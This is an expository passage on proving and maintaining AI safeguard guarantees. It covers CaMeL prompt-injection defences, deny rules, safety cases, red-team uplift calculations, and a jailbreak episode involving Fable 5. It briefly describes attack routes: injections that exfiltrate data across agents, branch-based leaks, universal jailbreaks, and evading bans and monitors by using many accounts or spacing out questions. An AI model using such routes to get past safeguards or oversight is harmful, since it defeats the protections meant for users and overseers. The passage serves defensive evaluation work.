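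A program's branches can leak data too. For example, a program might send the attacker a 1 if a value meets some condition and a 0 otherwise. Both messages are harmless constants, so they pass a check on their contents. But if an injected instruction makes the value depend on Alice's private notes, the attacker learns something about them. Dongol proved that this attack works against the labels CaMeL uses in its normal mode. A stricter mode, which Dongol didn't analyse, is meant to prevent it.

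The property also doesn't automatically carry over to a group of agents. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL protected each agent separately. One agent fetched information about job applicants from a database, and another sent it to coworkers. A coordinating agent put the database text into its instructions to the sending agent, which treated everything it received as trusted. As a result, an injection in the database got the sending agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

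Their solution gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with 949 attack cases for each of five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.0% of the time even without CaMeL, so the benchmark result alone is weak evidence. The interpreter's rule is stronger evidence because it also applies to attacks nobody has written yet.

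Other failures involve the order of actions. A policy that checks one tool call at a time can't easily require an agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer, or to close every incident it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore use software to check every path through the program before it runs. Their method caught all seven unsafe programs they wrote for a security-incident agent, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose the rules to show what CaMeL's policies can't express, so the result doesn't measure how common such failures are.

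### A deny rule beside a conformal gate

Fixed rules can also work alongside a statistical filter. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, studied systems that decide who may open, send or change a document. A trained classifier proposes a decision. A conformal gate, calibrated on requests that the system should refuse, limits how often the classifier wrongly grants one. A deny rule then refuses every request on a hand-written list, whatever the classifier and gate have decided.

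On an artificial policy the researchers wrote, the gate's false-permit rate was 0.46%, below its target of 0.5%. But the gate still granted 0.37% of the requests on the deny list. The deny rule reduced that share to zero.

The gate's guarantee allows this because it limits only an average. If requests for payroll files are on the list and make up one in 200 of the requests the gate should refuse, it can grant all of them and still meet a target of 0.5%. An attacker can also void the guarantee by sending altered requests that are no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples. The deny rule doesn't need exchangeability, but it protects only what is on its list. The classifier granted 27.6% of the unlisted requests it should have refused, with or without the rule.

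### Errors in the list

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati then tested how well people and language models write such lists. One of the researchers and three Claude models read plain-language descriptions of five public access policies and turned the prohibitions into deny rules without seeing the formal rules. A program compared each deny rule with every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy.

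Depending on the writer, 50% to 70% of the deny rules based on explicit restrictions were wrong because they refused something the policy allowed. For example, one sentence let only the sales department view invoices, but a rule elsewhere let auditors read them too. Other rules in the same policy allowed 97% of the wrongly refused requests. On the two policies that contained explicit restrictions, the unchecked lists would have blocked 16% to 78% of all legitimate requests.

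These errors make a system less useful but not less safe. However, 12 of the 113 deny rules the models wrote had no effect, and a company could mistake such a rule for protection. Three of the 12 restricted "registered" private receivers in a system where every private receiver was unregistered.

A correct list can also fail if the information it relies on is missing. In one simulation where attributes such as details of the user or document were missing, the deny rule failed to match 60% of the requests on its list. An attacker who controlled the classifier could have got all of those requests granted. The company can prevent this by refusing any request with missing attributes, though it would then refuse some legitimate ones.

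The program could check every possible request because requests were combinations of a limited number of users, documents and actions. Checking all the rules took about a tenth of a second on a 2014 laptop. The company can also check every possible tool call an agent could make if the arguments come from short lists, but it can't check every possible prompt.

### What has to be true instead

These guarantees replace the assumption about prompts with assumptions about the system. The policy must be correct, the code must enforce it, and the software must provide complete mediation, meaning that no action or outside text can bypass the policy.

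A correct policy has to allow useful work as well as prevent harm. Dongol notes that software blocking every tool call is trivially secure by the theorem's standard, so the company has to test usefulness separately.

It is hard to establish that code is correct because a proof usually describes a simplified model of the system. Dongol's proofs run to about 31,600 lines, but a bug in the deployed software, like the one in Anthropic's classifier test, could still break the guarantee. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, the restricted Python that CaMeL uses for its programs has features that make it difficult to give strong guarantees about data flow.

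Complete mediation can fail in less obvious ways. If the assistant's reply contains an image that loads from an attacker's server, the image's address can carry private data out without a tool call. An attacker can write in a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers, so the calendar isn't a trusted source. An assistant that remembers text between sessions may bring back a hostile instruction after the software has restored its tools.

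Attackers will look for such gaps. The company can't control which prompts people send, but it can inspect its own code and fix a gap for every later input.

### Why harmful text is harder to prevent

A program can check whether a recipient is on a list by comparing addresses. The company has no exact test for whether a paragraph would help somebody make a nerve agent, because that depends on the paragraph's meaning. It could forbid harmful answers, but it would need a classifier to enforce that policy, and the classifier would have the same error rates as the original filter and face the same adaptive attackers.

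CaMeL also addresses a different threat from jailbreaking. It treats the user's request as trusted and documents as untrusted, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. If someone asks for a poison recipe, the request reaches the privileged model as a trusted instruction, so separating instructions from data does not stop it.

Software can restrict the system's text to approved answers or simple values such as dates for every input, but a general chatbot would then lose most of its usefulness. The company can also keep dangerous files out of the assistant's reach, which stops the assistant from copying them but not from writing something similar based on its training.

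Fixed limits can still support a statistical guarantee about text. For example, a company can cap each account at the number of tries assumed in its tests.

### Do agents need three layers?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe. Their example is a care robot that visits patients. Before it sets off, the first layer checks that its plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the rules, such as not disturbing patients during rest periods. The second layer uses sensors to check that conditions are suitable, and blocks a visit if the room is closed for a medical procedure. The third layer controls the robot's movements.

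Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, which states that if certain conditions hold, the layer ensures a certain property with at least a stated probability. The first layer's guarantee provides the conditions that the second assumes, and the second does the same for the third. If the three properties hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all of them hold together with probability at least

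p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

With 99% for each, the result is at least 97%, even if failures in different layers tend to occur together.

The timing argument correctly shows that some checks have to happen later, since nobody can check a room's condition before the sensors have measured it, but it doesn't show that the checks need three separate components. The paper accepts that one component could carry out all three stages internally, but counts this as rebuilding the three-layer structure, so the claim that three layers are necessary is partly a matter of definition. An email assistant has no physical movements to control, so the third layer may be of little use there.

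The probabilities are a bigger problem under attack, because an attacker may find a plan that always gets past the first layer. Then p₁ is zero for that plan and the formula guarantees nothing. The second layer's contract doesn't help either, because its assumption has failed. Bensalem and colleagues focus on safety more than security, and they list changes after deployment and estimation from dependent data as open problems.

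A fixed rule is most useful in such a system if it doesn't rely on the earlier layers. The deny rule in the access-control study refuses listed requests even if an attacker controls the classifier. The company could similarly protect Alice's assistant by letting it send email only to her contacts. A jailbreak that gets past the text filter could still change what a message says, but the message could only go to one of her contacts.

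## Writing a claim that holds when users adapt, and keeping it true

A fixed software rule can stop Alice's assistant from writing to strangers, but no such rule can prevent a general chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, so the company has to rely on its filter to catch harmful text. The company needs a claim about the filter that can stay true while people study it. Anyone who finds one prompt that passes the filter can make "misses at most 1% of attacks" false by sending that prompt repeatedly. A sturdier claim states a limit on what a specified kind of person can achieve with a specified amount of effort, and lists in advance the events that would invalidate it.

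### A template for the claim

The table fills in seven fields for the company's filter. All the entries are invented.

| Field | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | A working answer to any of ten set questions about making nerve agents |
| Users covered | People without specialist training who work alone |
| What they can see | The chatbot's replies, notices that a prompt was blocked, and anything public about the filter |
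| Tries and budget | 300 prompts over at most three accounts, 40 hours and $500 |
| Evidence | 299 testers, picked at random from a pool of security researchers, worked within these limits and none succeeded |
| Period of validity | 90 days, for one version of the chatbot and filter |
| Events that withdraw the claim | A working jailbreak becomes public, users get around the account limit, or the company changes the chatbot, the filter or its identity checks |

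The company can say, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of the people in this pool would get a working answer within these limits. User adaptation doesn't automatically make this claim false, because the testers adapted too. Applying the result to attackers requires judging that untrained people working alone are no better at evading the filter than these researchers, and the 95% confidence doesn't cover that judgement.

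The company has to be able to observe the events in the last field. It can't see a jailbreak that circulates in a private chat group, so the claim also needs an end date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, similarly commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold.

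Even if a claim of this kind is true, the company can't infer from it how much harm the remaining 1% could do, or whether people who want to cause harm would spend 40 hours trying.

### From effort to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to answer both questions in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They write one for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt to cause such harm as more than two weeks of work.

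The developer wants to show that the assistant adds no more than a threshold T to the expected harm. The argument has four main parts: the assistant could exceed T only through novices who follow one known route, the tests don't understate the risk from those novices, the developer will correct any problem within a month, and the safeguards will stay in place. The developer estimates the risk in five steps.

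1. Baseline: experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how much damage a success does, and how the chance of success grows with time if there is no assistant.
2. Unprotected assistant: the developer uses capability tests to estimate the same curve for someone whose assistant answers everything. Clymer and colleagues call this a time-cost curve.
3. Red team: testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how many they obtain against the time they spend evading the safeguards.
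4. Safeguarded assistant: the developer adds the evasion time to the time-cost curve, so that each level of success takes longer to reach.
5. Uplift: the developer averages the chance of success over the time that attackers are willing to spend, converts it into expected harm, and subtracts the baseline.

In symbols, the risk in each situation is

R = a × D × E[ p(T′) ],

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and T′ is the time a random attacker is willing to spend. Clymer and colleagues call the distribution of T′ "willingness to pay", though attackers pay in time.

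Suppose an attacker with an unprotected assistant makes Q requests per day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days. The fourth step then sets

p_safeguarded( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unprotected( r/Q ).

The attacker makes the same requests in the same order but needs E(r) more days to reach the same point.

### The calculation with invented numbers

Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack, a successful attack kills 100 people on average, and the company's threshold is ten expected deaths a year. With an unprotected assistant, an attacker makes one request a day. The chance of success is zero after 10 days, 1% after one month, 4% after three, 5% after four and 10% after twelve.

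Red teamers need a day and a half to get each answer past the filter, and bans add another half-day per answer. Thirty answers take 60 days of evasion on top of 30 days of work, so the attacker needs three months to do what would take one month with an unprotected assistant.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success, no assistant | Success, unprotected assistant | Success, safeguarded assistant |
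|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 5% | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.125% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 2.5 | 44 | 10 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 7.5 expected deaths a year to the baseline, below the threshold of ten. Without safeguards it would add 41.5. Much of the reduction comes from attackers who give up after a month, because by then they have obtained only ten days' worth of help.

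If evading the safeguards takes long enough, the formula can give a lower chance of success with the assistant than without it. An attacker would then ignore the assistant, so the company should use whichever chance is higher. Otherwise it would credit its safeguards with preventing attacks that don't involve the assistant.

### Do the testers resemble the attackers?

Clymer and colleagues require the average tester to be more competent than the average novice. They would hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pay them a bonus for results, and drop those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors would own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder gains if the model passes. Unlike real attackers, testers could attempt requests in any order and would see a score for each answer. A public bounty programme would bring in a wider range of people.

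These precautions work better against skill than against persistence. If attackers in the invented example need only half as much evasion time per answer as the testers did, the added deaths rise from 7.5 to about 16 a year, well over the threshold. This estimate assumes straight lines between the known points of the curve.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's position on this problem. They accept that a bad actor may try much harder than a red team, and they compensate by giving the team full knowledge of the safeguards or by loosening the safeguards' thresholds. They also want the team to be separate from the people who build the safeguards, to reduce shared blind spots. But a test can't show whether full knowledge of the safeguards makes up for an attacker's six extra months of effort.

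In their view, red teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The uplift model relates the two, mostly using expert estimates. In the example, the red team's results determine only the two days per answer.

The baseline is hard to estimate too. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises end once harmful content appears and rarely measure what people could achieve with ordinary tools such as web search. A company can get better evidence from an uplift trial, which compares how well people with and without the assistant do on a safe substitute for the dangerous task.

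### What happens when attackers share

The model assumes that attempts are independent and that each attacker must do all the work of evading the safeguards. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can evade the safeguards with almost no effort. The safeguarded assistant then behaves like the unprotected one, and in the example the added deaths rise towards 41.5 a year.

Clymer and colleagues expect this to happen, and note that the people who find and share a jailbreak may not want to cause harm themselves. The developer they describe therefore keeps its red team working after release and lets it search social media and black markets, as an attacker would. The developer also pays for reported jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

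If a universal jailbreak appears, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out the rest of the plan.

That delay depends on the further assumption that an attacker gains nothing from more than a fixed number of answers a day. Someone who expects a patch could ask every question in one afternoon and save the replies, which the company can't take back by restricting access later. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, although the publicity easily could.

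Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't suit harms that take only a few requests or a few days, and they leave those as an open problem. The company's single question about a nerve agent may be closer to this case than to a project lasting months.

### Estimating motivation

Nobody has a reliable sample of people who would make a chemical weapon if they could, so the developer has to ask experts how many would try and how long they would persist. Their answers can decide whether the assistant passes the test. In the example, suppose the share of attackers who would spend a year is 10% instead of 5%, and 65% would spend only a month. An expert could hardly tell this population from the original one, but the added deaths rise from 7.5 to 10.5 and the assistant fails.

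Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none and that developers can choose cautious values. They also warn that too much caution leads to false alarms and burdens developers unnecessarily.

The company can rely less on these guesses by reporting the share of the added risk that its safeguards remove. The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out of this ratio, and motivation has less effect. In the example, the safeguards remove 82% of the added risk with the first set of attackers and 78% with the second. The ratio is still sensitive to the red team's result, and falls to 61% if evasion takes half as long. It also can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, so the company still needs a range of estimates for the total.

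### Bans and rate limits

After release, the company can slow an attack by limiting what each account can do. Suppose it bans an account after ten blocked prompts, and each of an attacker's prompts has an independent 1% chance of passing. The attacker then has a 9.6% chance of succeeding with each account before the ban, and needs about 10.5 accounts on average. The bans add about 47 days if identity checks make replacing an account take five days, but less than an hour if replacing it takes five minutes.

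Clymer and colleagues measure this effect separately, since testers who keep losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks. Testers can't try illegal methods, such as using stolen identities, so experts have to estimate how long those would take.

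Bans make it harder to find a jailbreak but hardly affect someone who already has one, because prompts that pass the filter don't count towards a ban. They can also affect harmless users. If the filter blocks 1% of a chemist's prompts, the chemist reaches ten blocks after about 1,000 prompts. The developer in the safety case therefore suspends an account first, then warns the user, and bans only those who continue.

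A rate limit slows the search. At 20 prompts a day, a search that needs 2,000 prompts takes 100 days on one account but only one day on 100 accounts. Both measures therefore depend on how hard it is to open another account, and the company should withdraw its claim if verified accounts become cheap to buy.

### Monitoring many interactions

A monitor that reads an account's whole history is more likely than the filter to detect a plan spread over many harmless-looking questions. Suppose an attacker needs 30 answers, and on each day of activity the monitor has a 10% chance of detecting the plan and closing the account. An attacker who asks one question a day has about a 4% chance of getting all 30 answers, compared with 90% for one who asks them all in a single day.

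The company therefore gains from combining a monitor with a rate limit, because the limit exposes an attacker to the monitor for longer. An attacker can respond by using a new account for each question, so the monitor then has to link the accounts. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search after the fact for users involved in cyberattacks or biological misuse, and that they can gather evidence across several accounts.

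Such investigations need records. If a company deletes them after 30 days, someone who asks one question every two months never has two questions on file at once. Monitoring also comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, so it can support a claim about long projects but not about single answers.

### Patches and recertification

A patch limits how long a known jailbreak keeps working. In the safety case, the developer retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. If an attacker can use three answers a day, each jailbreak yields three answers, and a project that needs 30 answers requires ten different jailbreaks. But the 24 hours start only when the developer learns of the jailbreak. If discovery takes ten days, a single jailbreak yields all 30 answers.

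A patch may also block only the exact wording it was trained on. If testers find too few jailbreaks to show how well patching works, Clymer and colleagues suggest making edited versions of each and giving them to different testers, so that the result depends less on chance.

Every patch changes the filter that the company certified, but some patches preserve the old bound. If the company leaves the old filter in place and adds a rule that only blocks more prompts, the new system can't miss an attack that the old one caught. Its miss rate under P is no higher, so the 1% certificate still holds without new data, though harmless users may see more refusals. The result of an adaptive red-team test doesn't carry over as easily, because the new refusals give attackers different information.

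If the company retrains the filter instead, the new version may miss attacks that the old one caught, so the company needs fresh calibration data. If it retrains daily and issues a separate 95% certificate for each day's filter, up to 18 of a year's 365 certificates could be false on average. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the company would need to test each day's filter on 886 new attacks without a miss, instead of 299. It would need much less data if it added blocking rules daily but retrained and recertified only every few months.

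### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what can happen when a developer and a government haven't agreed on what would invalidate a safety claim. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers from the US government, AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually, and said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower ones. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to detect and stop successful attacks quickly. It kept customer data for 30 days to help with this.

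Three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also described the finding as a breach of the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. If that is right, the report is consistent with Anthropic's claim, which allowed for narrow jailbreaks, but would have contradicted a claim that the safeguards block every request they are designed to block.

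In summarizing its position, Anthropic named no finding that would justify withdrawing the model, and it said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic objected that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. A government could reasonably want a stricter standard for a model with unusual cyber capabilities, but both sides would benefit from writing that standard down before a release. Anthropic has since proposed using its draft severity scale to decide how to respond to a jailbreak. It promised to start deploying preliminary defences immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and set up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

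According to Anthropic, the classifier added for Fable 5's return blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. In the template's terms, the claim covers users who try that technique, and the evidence concerns single requests. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests. One miss in 200 would count as "over 99%" but still be compatible with a true miss rate above 2%. A miss isn't necessarily harmful, though. Anthropic said the few answers that still get through wouldn't be detailed enough to help an attacker.

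Attackers who switch techniques can undo much of the gain. Suppose 100 attackers use the reported technique and the classifier stops 99 of them. If 40 of those 99 switch to another technique that works half the time, 20 of them succeed. The number of successful attackers rises from one to 21, even though the classifier still blocks the original technique 99% of the time.

The patch's new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so these users still get an answer, but from an older and less capable model.

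### Safety cases in a developer's policy

OpenAI has been moving towards written safety arguments since at least April 2025, when its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced Safeguards Reports. These describe how the company designs its safeguards and checks that they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports, assesses the remaining risk and advises OpenAI's leaders on whether to release a model. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

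In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as "an aspirational north star". It proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and acknowledged that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. These guidelines concern what a model might do during training, so they don't address users who attempt jailbreaks.

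OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, also covers public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. Outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse. OpenAI said it had held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A review that can delay a release is stronger than a document written after the decision, but developers need to repeat it after release, when many more people are looking for jailbreaks.

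Outside assessors can help with that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days earlier, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. If assessors like these can see reports of jailbreaks, they can check whether anything has happened that should lead a company to withdraw a claim. The company shouldn't judge this alone, because it loses money when it has to withdraw one.
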